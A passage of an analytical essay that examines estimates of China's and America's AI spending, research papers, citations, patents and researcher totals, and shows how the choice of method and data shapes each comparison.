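| CSET's strict definition | 3% | $1.6 billion |
| CSET's generous definition, before rounding | 13% | $7.0 billion |
| Any potential relation to AI | 51% | $27 billion |

None of the researchers endorsed the first or last of these totals. Colvin and colleagues rejected this kind of extrapolation, and the last share is a proportion of sub-projects rather than of money. But the table shows that the same budget can produce estimates of AI spending from less than half a billion dollars to more than $25 billion, depending on how loosely the analyst defines AI.

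The objection that CSET did not examine 90 percent of the money weakens its range more than its upper limit. AI's share of the unexamined money could easily have been 1 percent or 8 percent, but it would have had to be about a third for the total to reach $20 billion. If the sampled programmes were unusually rich in AI, as Colvin and colleagues suspected, the true figure was probably nearer the bottom of CSET's range. Tax breaks and subsidies are a bigger gap, because they support companies without appearing as research spending.

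### Guidance funds and the tens of billions

Ten months before the CSET estimate, Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reached a very different conclusion. He had travelled to China four times in late 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he wrote that national and local spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". His evidence was that at least two regional governments had each committed to investing 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). These were presumably Tianjin and Shanghai, which both announced AI funds of that size in 2018.

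Such money usually goes through guidance funds. A central or local authority puts in some capital and invites private investors, large companies and state-owned enterprises to add much more. The fund's managers buy stakes in companies. To attract private partners, the government often gives up part of its share of the profits but bears its share of the losses. Acharya and Arnold left these funds out of their research estimate because a company can spend an investment on sales staff or office space as readily as on research. They considered the funds closer to American venture capital.

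The announced size of a guidance fund is also a poor measure of its spending. One fund in Hubei aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, almost a third of the province's annual economic output. Shanghai's AI fund started work in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. Most funds plan to invest over periods of up to ten years, so treating a fund's total as one year's spending can overstate annual spending tenfold, even if the fund raises all the money.

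Acharya and Arnold estimated what the funds might have invested in AI during 2018. They identified 48 funds with some focus on AI or other advanced technology, which had targets of $628 billion in total. They assumed that the funds had raised a third of that, invested a fifth of their capital during the year, and put 5 to 20 percent of the investment into AI:

$$628 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{5} \times (0.05 \text{ to } 0.20) \approx 2 \text{ to } 8 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

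They considered these assumptions generous and suspected that the real amount was lower. Colvin and colleagues instead set a ceiling of about $6 billion, the total venture capital that Chinese AI companies received in 2018, reasoning that guidance funds could not have supplied more than that. This ceiling is uncertain because counts of Chinese AI funding for that year ranged from $5 billion to more than $31 billion, and the higher figure covered only six months.

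Much of the dispute disappears when the figures cover the same kind of spending over the same period. If both 100 billion yuan pledges were spread over ten years, they would amount to about $3 billion a year. The upper ends of CSET's ranges for guidance funds and research add up to roughly $16 billion for 2018, some of it private money. Allen didn't specify a period, and spending at that rate would total tens of billions over several years. His statement is therefore defensible as a description of total commitments, but not as an estimate of annual research spending. The remaining dispute is over how much of the pledged money arrived, and the evidence from Shanghai supports CSET.

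Comparisons with America made the mismatch worse. CSET's *China's AI spending difficult to compare, harder to assess* quotes Allen comparing Shanghai's $15 billion over ten years with $2 billion over five from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The ratio between these totals is more than seven to one, but the ratio per year is less than four to one ($1.5 billion to $0.4 billion). The comparison is also between a city's investment target, partly dependent on outside investors, and the actual programme of one American agency.

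### What the Chinese military buys

In 2021 CSET researchers found firmer evidence of military spending by examining more than 18,300 public contracts that the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. From these they estimated that the Chinese military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI-related technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. The purchases included systems to identify undersea vehicles, track American ships and simulate operations against Taiwan.

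The upper figure matches the defence ceiling in CSET's 2019 estimate only by coincidence. The earlier figure covered research and development, while the later one covered contracts to buy equipment and services. A military can buy a finished system without funding the research behind it. The later data also excluded secret contracts, so the true total could be higher.

The newspaper's headline suggested that China was ahead in research, but the estimate was about contracts. Whether China was ahead also depended on which American figure was used. Earlier studies estimated that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. China leads if only the AI spending is counted. Including the other systems raises the American range to $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which probably puts America ahead. The contracts do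 rule out reading Jamieson's speech to mean that China's military was spending anything like $70 billion on AI in 2020, since its public contracts would then have been less than 4 percent of the total.

### The figure for 2025

The most prominent recent estimate of state spending comes from Bank of America. In June 2025 its analysts forecast that China would spend $84 billion to $98 billion on AI that year, including $56 billion of public investment, according to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions*. DW's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* (2025) put combined state and private spending at nearly $100 billion.

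*China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* reports the government's part as "up to 400 billion yuan", so VoxUkraine's $56 billion seems to be an upper limit stated without the "up to". The same account describes the figure as a forecast of capital spending, not of research. It also gives China's central science and technology budget for 2025 as 398 billion yuan for all fields. The near match with the bank's 400 billion may be a coincidence, since capital spending by state bodies can come from outside that budget. But if the money did come from the science budget, AI would have taken practically all of the central government's part, or about a third of the 1.24 trillion yuan that China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports as total science and technology spending.

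Bank of America's forecast of private spending is hard to reconcile with other data. The bank expected internet companies to spend about 172 billion yuan in 2025. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies would raise their AI capital spending by 103 percent to 932 billion yuan in 2026, which implies about 459 billion yuan for 2025. The two firms may have covered different companies, but a gap that wide is a reason not to rely on the bank's division between public and private money.

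China has also continued to announce large guidance funds. In March 2025 officials unveiled a state venture fund for AI and other advanced technology that they expected to raise $138 billion. The money is to come from local governments and private firms over 20 years, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. That averages about $7 billion a year for all the technologies together. Guidance funds across all sectors have gathered $1.1 trillion in committed capital over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

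CSET's method still gives a rough estimate for research alone. In 2018, about 52 percent of China's science and technology spending was itemised research and development. If that proportion held in 2025, research and development spending would be around 650 billion yuan, and an AI share of 3 to 10 percent would be $3 billion to $9 billion. AI's share has almost certainly risen since 2018, when the language models that now dominate the field barely existed. If it has tripled, the upper estimate would be about $27 billion. Annual AI research spending in the tens of billions of dollars, very unlikely in 2018, is now possible.

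## Counts of research papers and citations

In October 2016, nine months before China's State Council released its AI plan, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, counted journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. It found that China was publishing more of them each year than the United States. China also led in a second chart, which covered only articles that had been cited at least once. Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* explains in its text that the count covered articles containing those phrases, but its headline refers to AI research as a whole.

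The count favoured China by leaving out conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), Chinese journal articles on AI received slightly more of the world's citations than American ones in 2020 (20.7 against 19.8 percent), but American conference papers received 40.1 percent and Chinese ones 11.8 percent. The second chart was also a weak test of quality, because a single citation is a very low bar. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *China Has Now Eclipsed The US in AI Research*, took one citation as "an indication that the papers were influential". Searching for a phrase also misses relevant papers that don't use it, as MIT Technology Review warned beside its own chart of companies' "deep learning" papers.

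Broader counts suggest that China had caught up in volume years earlier. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched Scopus, a commercial database of abstracts, for a long list of AI terms. In their data, Chinese institutions matched American ones in mid-2008. The three RAND researchers added up the results for each term, so a paper that used two terms counted twice. They also missed most work in Chinese. Scopus had 4,365 Chinese papers on machine learning, while a search for the Mandarin term in CNKI, a Chinese database, returned 10,733. Including that work would presumably move the date even earlier.

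### The Allen Institute's forecast

In 2019 Cady and Etzioni, two researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, tried to measure the quality of AI papers as well as their quantity. *China May Overtake US in AI Research* analysed more than two million AI papers in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a Microsoft database. The researchers ranked each year's papers by citations and calculated China's and the US's shares of the top 50, 10 and 1 percent. They then drew a straight line through the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines until they crossed.

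In Cady and Etzioni's analysis of AI papers, which country led depended on how selective the measure was. China passed the United States in total papers in 2006. They projected that it would take the lead in the most-cited 50 percent of papers in 2019, the top 10 percent in 2020 and the top 1 percent in 2025. In 2018 the United States had 29 percent of the papers in the top 10 percent, down from 47 percent in 1982, and China had 26.5 percent. The United States was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards, which committees decide.

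Cady and Etzioni assigned papers to countries by a rough rule. They counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or if its name included "China", "Chinese" or one of several places such as Beijing. The rule classed Alibaba as American because of its .com address. Taken literally, it also left out American government laboratories and the Allen Institute itself, whose address ends in .org. They checked the .com problem and found it small, since fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had an author with a .com address.

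The timing of the data is a bigger concern. Cady and Etzioni used a version of the database from 21 February 2019, so papers published in 2018 had had between seven weeks and fourteen months to attract citations. The last point on each line was therefore the least reliable, and it strongly affects where the lines cross.

Straight lines can also fail badly when a country stops catching up and becomes one of the leaders. Ish and his colleagues found that the number of Chinese papers grew exponentially at one rate until it matched the American number, and at a much lower rate afterwards. Their estimates imply annual growth of

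$$e^{0.2935}-1 \approx 34\% \quad \text{(before)}, \qquad e^{0.2935-0.2210}-1 \approx 8\% \quad \text{(after)}.$$

The number of Chinese papers would have grown nineteenfold in the ten years from 2008 at the earlier rate, but only about twofold at the later rate.

Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* repeated the 2020 date and the condition that the trend continue. MIT Technology Review presented the study as solving the problem of judging the quality of Chinese research, though Cady and Etzioni themselves called raw citation counts "a noisy measure of impact".

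Later data support the direction of the forecast better than its dates. In 2020 China passed the United States in citations to journal articles but remained far behind in citations to conference papers, according to the same Microsoft database. By 2023, Chinese papers had 22.6 percent of the world's citations across all types of publication, and American papers had 13.0 percent. With a gap that wide, China had probably also taken the lead in the top tenth of papers, though these figures don't measure that directly. The 2025 date is harder to check because the top 1 percent of a year's papers is now about 2,600 papers, and Stanford ranks only the top 100.

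### Papers from an unknown country

Stanford's AI Index is now a standard source for national shares of AI research. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) introduced a new method. It takes papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and keeps those that are in English and labelled as computer science. An automatic classifier then searches each title and abstract for the names of AI topics and for words with related meanings, discards outlying matches and adds broader topics. A paper that applies AI to economics can be excluded before this step if OpenAlex labels it as social science.

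Each country with an author on a paper gets one full count. A paper by two researchers in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. The published shares still add up to exactly 100 percent, so the compilers must divide by the total of these national counts, which includes that paper twice, rather than by the number of papers.

China's share of AI publications was 23.2 percent for 2023 in the 2025 edition and 17.8 percent for 2024 in the 2026 edition. The drop probably reflects a change in the data, although at face value it would mean that China's output fell by almost a fifth while the world's rose by 6 percent. The share of papers from an unknown country rose from 20.7 to 39.3 percent, which Stanford HAI attributes to probable changes in the coverage of metadata (the catalogue's records of authors and their institutions). The shares of all the named countries and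 regions fell, India's by 18 percent and Europe's by 27, whereas a real decline in Chinese research would have raised the other shares.

Removing the unknown papers from the total makes China's decline disappear:

$$\frac{23.20}{100-20.65} \approx 29.2\% \quad \text{(2023)}, \qquad \frac{17.76}{100-39.25} \approx 29.2\% \quad \text{(2024)}.$$

The American share goes from 11.6 to 12.0 percent by the same calculation, instead of falling from 9.2 to 7.3.

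This correction assumes that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. If a fraction $q$ of the unknown papers is Chinese, China's share in 2024 is $17.76 + 39.25q$ percent, and the trend depends on $q$.

| Chinese share of the unknown papers | China's share, 2023 | China's share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 25.6% |
| 29% | 29.2% | 29.1% |
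| 40% | 31.5% | 33.5% |

There is some reason to think that the true value is below 29 percent. Catalogues probably lack institutions more often for preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal or conference accepts them, and Americans post more of these. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) put the American share of AI preprints at 32.5 percent in 2021 and China's at 16.6. If the unknown papers had that mix, China's share would have slipped from about 27 to 24 percent, and the American share would have been about 20 percent in 2024. So a small decline is possible, but the published one is mostly an artefact. (Stanford may also have revised the 2023 shares. Its 2026 text says the American share fell by 3 points, but the figures in the two editions differ by only 1.9.)

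China's lead over the United States is much more certain than either trend. American institutions would be ahead of Chinese ones only if their share of the unknown papers were 27 percentage points higher than China's.

### Totals for a single year

The world total depends just as much on the method. The 2022 edition gives 334,497 papers for 2021, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives 496,010. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 242,290 for 2022 and growth of 1.1 percent, which implies about 239,700 for 2021. In the table, the 2025 edition's total for 2022 is also derived from a published growth rate.

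| Edition | 2010 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162,444 | 334,497 | | | CSET's merged databases, English only |
| 2023 | 200,000 | 496,010 | | | Chinese-language papers added |
| 2024 | 88,000 | 239,700 | 242,290 | | Different databases and a new classifier |
| 2025 | | | 202,800 | 242,740 | OpenAlex, another classifier, computer science only |

CSET supplied the data for the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions. Most of the 48 percent rise in the 2023 edition seems to come from CSET's search for Chinese AI terms. The count of theses from 2021, for instance, rose from about 1,100 to almost 30,000. Late records also account for some of the rise. The counts of preprints and conference papers, which are mostly in English, grew by 15 and 18 percent, and Stanford had warned a year earlier that its figures for 2021 might be incomplete.

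The total then fell by half because CSET stopped using two large databases, CNKI and Dimensions, added three other sources and replaced its classifier. Stanford said the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous edition's. It also described the new count as covering papers in English and Chinese, but according to the appendix, CSET used only those in English. The direction of a trend could also change between editions. In the 2022 and 2023 editions, the number of conference papers was about a fifth lower in 2021 than in 2019, but in the 2024 edition it rose by 39 percent between 2020 and 2021.

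Stanford's switch to OpenAlex in 2025 reduced the total for 2022 by another 16 percent. The 2022 total in the 2024 edition and the 2023 total in the 2025 edition differ by only 0.2 percent, so a reader comparing them would conclude that AI research had stopped growing. In the 2025 edition's consistent series, the total grew 19.7 percent from 2022 to 2023.

These revisions moved national shares too. China's share of AI journal articles in 2021 rose from 31.0 percent in the 2022 edition to 39.8 percent in the 2023 edition, and the American share fell from 13.7 to 10.0. The change in conference citations is more striking, because it nearly erased an American lead:

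| Share of citations to AI conference papers, 2021 | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 edition | 29.5% | 15.3% | 14.2 points |
| 2023 edition | 23.9% | 22.0% | 1.8 points |

Chinese-language papers mostly cite other Chinese work, which probably explains much of this. The 2023 edition says that the gap is narrowing, and it may have been. But both rows describe 2021, so the twelve points that China appears to gain on the United States between the two editions do not show a change over time.

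### The most cited papers

China had more than twice the American share of AI papers in 2024 and a larger share of all citations, at 20.6 percent against 12.6 percent. But the United States had 46 of the year's 100 most cited papers, and China had 41. The average American paper also received about 45 percent more citations than the average Chinese one, based on each country's share of citations divided by its share of papers for 2023.

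Total citations partly reflect the size of a country's research workforce. If researchers tend to cite their compatriots, a country with more researchers gains citations for that reason alone. Cady and Etzioni planned to investigate this possibility. Europe, which rarely appears in discussions of a race, was about one point behind China in total citations in 2024 and well ahead of the United States.

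Counting only the top 100 papers avoids rewarding volume, but it covers about one paper in 2,600. In 2021 the United States had 64 of these papers and China had 33. By 2023 the United States had 50 and China had 34, so the gap shrank from 31 papers to 16, almost entirely because of the American decline. China's larger gain came in 2024, when its count rose to 41.

Secrecy may explain part of the American decline. The number of top-100 papers written entirely by companies fell from 17 in 2021 to 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, and Stanford notes that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or disclose less. Companies write a larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China, so the American score falls more when companies publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold details of their most capable models. An American laboratory that withholds a discovery lowers its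 country's score in this ranking, even though the discovery may have increased the country's lead in AI.

That is the main reason to doubt the top 100 as a measure of who is ahead, but the counts are also small. Australia's rose from 2 to 14 in one year, so a difference of five papers between the United States and China is weak evidence of a lead. Papers from 2024 have also had little time to attract citations, and Stanford cautions that the list can change as citations accumulate.

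The order in 2024 may depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Stanford lists it separately, with 15 papers, whereas Cady and Etzioni included it in China's total. Some of those 15 papers probably also have mainland authors and so are already in China's count. If at least six have no mainland authors, adding Hong Kong's papers puts China ahead of the United States. Adding them could not have reversed the order from 2021 to 2023, when no place other than the United States and China had more than ten papers in a year.

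### China's rise in every database

China's lead varies in size, and sometimes disappears, depending on the database and the type of publication. The table's 2023 row excludes papers whose country is unknown. All the other figures are as Stanford published them.

| What the compilers counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers in Scopus, 2019 | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Journal articles in the Microsoft Academic Graph, 2020 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
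| English-language journal articles in CSET's data, 2021 | 31.0% | 13.7% |
| Journal articles in English or Chinese in CSET's data, 2021 | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| English-language preprints in CSET's data, 2021 | 16.6% | 32.5% |
| English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, 2023 | 29.2% | 11.6% |

All of these sources show China's long rise. Its output of peer-reviewed papers in Scopus grew 3.5-fold between 2014 and 2019, compared with 2.75-fold for the United States and twofold for the European Union. Its share of journal citations has increased gradually since 2010, and its share in OpenAlex increased steadily from 2016 to 2023. The United States had twice as many preprints as China in 2021, but Stanford found that China was catching up there too. The databases differ in language, type of publication and definition of AI, so no single choice of method could have produced this trend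 in all of them.

The date when China took the lead is much less certain. Cady and Etzioni put it at 2006, and Ish and his colleagues put it at 2008. In the 2021 AI Index, China passed the United States in journal articles briefly in 2004 and again in 2017. A writer can therefore make the overtaking look like a result of the State Council's plan by choosing 2017, or like old news by choosing 2006. It is also unclear how fast China is still gaining, because the unknown papers could hide either a rise or a fall in 2024.

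None of these counts shows that China has an unqualified lead in AI research. The 2025 edition ranked China first in total publications and the United States first in "highly influential research". A year later, the corresponding highlight began "China leads in research", although the United States still had more of the 100 most cited papers.

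## Counts of AI patents

China leads the United States by much more in patents than in research papers. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 74.2 percent were Chinese and 12.1 percent American. The American share had fallen from a peak of 42.8 percent in 2015, while China's had risen from under 20 percent.

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted 183,302 Chinese and 48,197 American grants in 2023. Their combined total for the two countries is nearly twice Stanford HAI's worldwide count for that year (about 121,000, judging by its growth rate for 2024).

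Stanford HAI also gives the American total for 2024 as 15,290 in the text and 15,920 in a chart. The chart is almost certainly right, because its figure fits both the published American share and the published rate of 4.68 patents per 100,000 inhabitants, which comes to about 15,900 for a population of 340 million. The text presumably has two digits swapped.

### One invention, several patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country for a limited time. The inventor files an application, and examiners at the national patent office decide, often years later, whether to grant it. A count of applications therefore includes some that examiners will reject, and a count of grants reflects older research. Many of the patents granted in 2024 probably cover work done before ChatGPT's release. Patent offices can also be slow to publish records, so Our World in Data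 (2025) left the latest years out of its series of AI patent applications, which stopped at 2020.

A company that wants protection in several countries must apply in each of them, and the resulting filings form a patent family. An analyst who counts families counts each invention once, but must then decide which country to credit. Stanford HAI uses the office that made the first grant. CSET uses the country of the first filing, according to Our World in Data (2026). *Translation to Impact* (2026), from the US government's statistical agency NCSES, divides each family among the countries where its inventors live. It credits India with 954 AI patents in 2024, while Stanford HAI credits it with about 530. The two may define AI differently, but Indian engineers also work for foreign companies that patent their inventions elsewhere first.

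Fang and colleagues counted every AI patent that the American and Chinese offices granted, whoever owned it, without grouping patents into families. If Samsung patents a Korean invention in both countries, the invention adds one to each total. Stanford HAI would count it once, as Korean, if the Korean office was the first to grant a patent on it.

### Why the two counts differ

Different definitions of AI explain much of the gap. Stanford HAI searches titles and abstracts for AI keywords and adds patents from a list of AI-related technical classes. Fang and colleagues used a language model trained on patent texts, and counted a patent if it belonged to any of seven fields: machine learning, language, speech, vision, planning, knowledge processing or hardware. By that definition, about a fifth of the patents each country granted in 2023 concern AI. Planning alone accounts for roughly 14 percent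 of all patents. The third-largest Chinese owner of planning patents is State Grid, an electricity company.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) allows a comparison over the same years. It uses the AI Index team's patent data but assigns each patent to the applicant's country.

| Count | United States | China | Chinese patents per American patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2010–2023 | 659,504 | 651,629 | 1.0 |
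| *Owning the Intelligence*, 2010–2023 | 80,371 | 220,463 | 2.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2023 | 48,197 | 183,302 | 3.8 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 15,920 | 97,990 | 6.2 |

For 2010 to 2023, the method of Fang and colleagues triples the Chinese total but multiplies the American one by eight. One reason for the difference is foreign ownership. Five of the ten largest owners of American AI patents in their data are Japanese or Korean (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba), while the ten largest in China are all Chinese. Their broad definition also seems to favour the United States in earlier years, since in 2014 it covered 15 percent of American patents and only 3 percent of Chinese ones. Missing data explain some of the remaining difference, because about 17 percent of the patents used in *Owning the Intelligence* have no recorded applicant.

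The choice of method therefore determines whether China leads over the whole period, but it doesn't affect which country has led recently. Fang and colleagues found that China has granted more AI patents than the United States each year since 2020, and the American total has since fallen along with American patenting in general.

Claims about how far each country specialises in AI are less robust. In *Owning the Intelligence*, AI accounts for about 9 percent of American patents and under 2 percent of Chinese ones, which suggests that China pays it relatively little attention. Fang and colleagues put the share at about 20 percent in both countries in 2023. Part of the disagreement comes from the total used for China. *Owning the Intelligence* divides by 14.7 million patents, but Fang and colleagues found only 5.4 million Chinese invention patents in the same period. The larger total presumably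 includes utility models, a lesser kind of patent that examiners barely check. Dividing by the smaller total would raise the under-2-percent figure to about 4 percent.

### Right totals from wrong patents

Nobody can read millions of patents, so analysts rely on software to decide which ones concern AI. Two measures describe its errors. Precision is the fraction of the flagged patents that really are about AI, and recall is the fraction of the real AI patents that the software flags:

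$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real AI patents flagged}}{\text{all patents flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real AI patents flagged}}{\text{all real AI patents}}.$$

Dividing a classifier's recall by its precision gives the number of patents it flags for each actual AI patent. Researchers at the US patent office released a classifier in 2021 that had a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. Fang and colleagues report a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent for theirs.

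| For every 100 real AI patents | Patent office, 2021 | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 38 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 55 | 3 |
| Total flagged | 93 | 94 |
| Missed | 62 | 9 |

The totals are almost identical, and both are close to 100. But most of the patents in the older classifier's total are not about AI, and they happen to make up for most of the AI patents it missed. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that a classifier works. The errors also stop cancelling out if they are more common in one country or one kind of company.

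The new classifier is probably better, but by less than these scores suggest, because it was tested on easier documents. Fang and colleagues used part of the patent office's training data, which consists of very clear AI patents and other patents chosen for being unlike them. Patent examiners checked the older classifier on 368 documents from outside its training data. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) reports that on such documents even examiners had a precision of only 34.8 percent and a recall of 81.6 percent. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, nevertheless set the two pairs of scores side by side and described the result as the first reliable comparison of the two countries.

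False alarms also accumulate, because Fang and colleagues ran a separate classifier for each of the seven fields and needed only one to respond. In the tests, each wrongly accepted between 0 and 2.5 percent of the patents outside its field, and these rates add up to about 5 percent. If the errors fell on different patents, about a fifth of the patents in each country's count for 2023 would not concern AI. In the Chinese count for 2010 to 2023 it would be more than a third, because AI made up a smaller share of all patents in the earlier years. (These are rough figures, since there were only 14 false alarms in all the tests.)

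No one has measured the classifier's precision or recall on Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues showed that the Chinese patents they classed as AI cite American AI patents more often than other Chinese patents do, and use vocabulary more similar to theirs. That is good evidence that the classifier finds AI patents in China, but it doesn't show how many the classifier misses or wrongly includes.

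The patent office has since replaced its 2021 classifier. Among documents published from 1976 to 2020, including applications, the old version flagged about 1.5 million as AI and the new one 2.3 million, with fewer than 1.2 million flagged by both. Pairolero and colleagues hand-checked 229 of the documents that the two versions classified differently. On these, the new version had 68 percent precision and 79 percent recall, compared with 50 and 21 percent for the old.

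Human judgement limits how far any classifier can improve. Three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new version had flagged. One judged that 59 percent concerned AI, and another judged that 20 percent did. The samples were random, so the reviewers must have had different ideas of what AI is. Pairolero and colleagues point out that many patents describe software that receives data and acts on it, and that it is hard to say when this becomes AI. The definition also has to change with the technology. The OECD designed the method in *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) so that analysts could easily add new terms from generative AI, and these additions may also increase future counts.

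### Subsidies and filings abroad

Even a perfect classifier would count a trivial invention and an important one equally. Critics of China's patent boom argue that subsidies and official targets have filled the total with trivial ones. If a subsidy exceeds the cost of filing, an application is profitable even when the invention is worthless. Fang and colleagues mention the concern that such programmes lead universities and state-owned companies to produce patents of little economic use, citing a 2015 study by Dang and Motohashi on how subsidies affected patent quality in China. Examiners reject some weak applications, so subsidies should distort counts of granted patents less than counts of applications.

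The problem may have eased since then. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate the importance of Chinese patents in all fields from 1985 to 2019. The average rating fell between 2000 and 2010 but later rose. But the data end before the years in which China granted most of its AI patents, so the improvement may not extend to those patents.

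Applying abroad costs money and exposes an invention to a second set of examiners, so owners tend to do it only for patents they value. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that Chinese applicants file abroad for less than 10 percent of their applications. This is weak evidence of low quality, because the newsletter gives no American figure for comparison and a company that sells only in China has little reason to patent anywhere else.

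Patent counts also depend on how keen a company is to patent. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that IBM received 9,138 AI patents between 2010 and 2023, more than Google and Microsoft combined. OpenAI was not among the 20 largest recipients.

### Which patents other inventors cite

A forward citation is a reference to a patent in a later one. American patents received 51.9 percent of the forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, so these totals partly reflect the amount of domestic patenting, much as paper citations reflect the number of researchers. *Owning the Intelligence* gives a breakdown for patents granted through 2023:

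| Source of the citations | To American AI patents | To Chinese AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 759,316 | 590,617 |
| The other of the two countries | 137,950 | 26,331 |
| Japan, South Korea and the European Union | 144,751 | 17,221 |

Domestic patents supplied 93 percent of the citations to Chinese patents and 73 percent of those to American ones. The last row is the fairest comparison, because it leaves out both countries' preference for their own work. In that row, the United States leads by more than eight to one, even though China had almost three times as many patents. Part of that lead must come from age and language, since American patents are older on average and foreign inventors may find them easier to read.

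Age is less likely to explain the share of patents that nobody cites. Stanford HAI estimates that 44 percent of Chinese AI patents are still uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American ones, and its method adjusts for patents published less than ten years ago. But South Korea's share is almost as high, at 42 percent, so a large uncited share isn't unique to China or its subsidies.

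### What investors and private companies make of Chinese patents

Citations are only one sign of a patent's quality. Stanford HAI and *Owning the Intelligence* both refer to a 2021 study which found that the usual measures, including citations, renewals and stock-market reactions, often produce conflicting results about which patents are good.

Chinese AI patents look better when judged by stock prices. Fang and colleagues estimated a patent's value from unusual movements in its owner's share price around the time of the grant. AI patents were worth more than other patents in all seven fields, in both China and the United States. Investors would have little reason to value AI patents more highly if companies had obtained them only to collect subsidies. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in market size.

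This evidence covers only listed companies. SCCEI's summary wrongly extends it to patents held by universities and state-owned enterprises. Some state-controlled companies are listed, so the sample may include them, but Fang and colleagues give no separate result for them. Universities have no share price, so the evidence excludes them. This matters because six of the 20 largest recipients of AI patents in *Owning the Intelligence* are Chinese universities.

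To assess universities and state firms, Fang and colleagues used citations by private Chinese companies. They compared patents from private companies, state-owned enterprises and research institutions, dividing each group's share of those citations by its share of patents and scaling the three results to sum to 1. Private companies scored 0.467, state-owned enterprises 0.321 and research institutions 0.212. Fang and colleagues added the last two to get 0.533, and concluded that private companies were more likely to build on state-sector patents than on one another's.

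That conclusion doesn't follow. If private companies cited all patents equally, each group would score 0.333, and the two state groups together would score 0.667. Their actual combined score is 0.533, so private companies favour one another's patents. They cite state-owned enterprises' patents at close to the neutral rate, which is some evidence that those patents are useful, but they cite research institutions' patents much less.

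### Who learns from whom

According to Stanford HAI, American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues found the opposite, that Chinese AI inventors rely heavily on American patents while Americans rely much less on Chinese ones.

Stanford HAI most likely described the flow of citations backwards, since the AI Index team's own data support Fang and colleagues. *Owning the Intelligence*, which uses those data, reports that Chinese patents cite American AI patents 137,950 times and American patents cite Chinese ones 26,331 times. Stanford HAI's later edition adds only one more year of grants. For that year to reverse the imbalance, it would have had to add at least 111,000 more American citations of Chinese patents than Chinese citations of American ones. That is about four times the 26,331 recorded over the previous fourteen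 years.

The imbalance is larger after adjusting for the number of patents available to cite. The average American AI patent received 1.7 citations from China, while the average Chinese one received 0.12 from the United States. Fang and colleagues found that inventors in each country have cited the other's patents more intensively since about 2005, with no sign of a break by 2023.

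## Totals of AI researchers

Analysts can search records of papers and patents, but no register lists the world's AI researchers. CSET noted in a study of the American AI workforce that the field has no accepted definition of an "AI expert". Between 2017 and 2019, companies and universities published world totals ranging from fewer than 10,000 people to 1.9 million.

### From 10,000 people to 1.9 million

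The largest total came from LinkedIn. China Daily's *China important AI professionals' destination* (2017) reports that 1.9 million AI professionals had registered on the site by the end of March 2017, including more than 850,000 in the United States and more than 50,000 in China. LinkedIn counted only technical staff such as engineers, according to TechNode (2017).

Later that year, the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated the total at about 300,000, of whom roughly 200,000 had jobs and the rest were still studying. An article quoted on Slashdot called these figures "unavoidably speculative" because Tencent gave little detail of how it had reached them. Tencent also estimated that fewer than 1,000 people belonged to the top tier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*.

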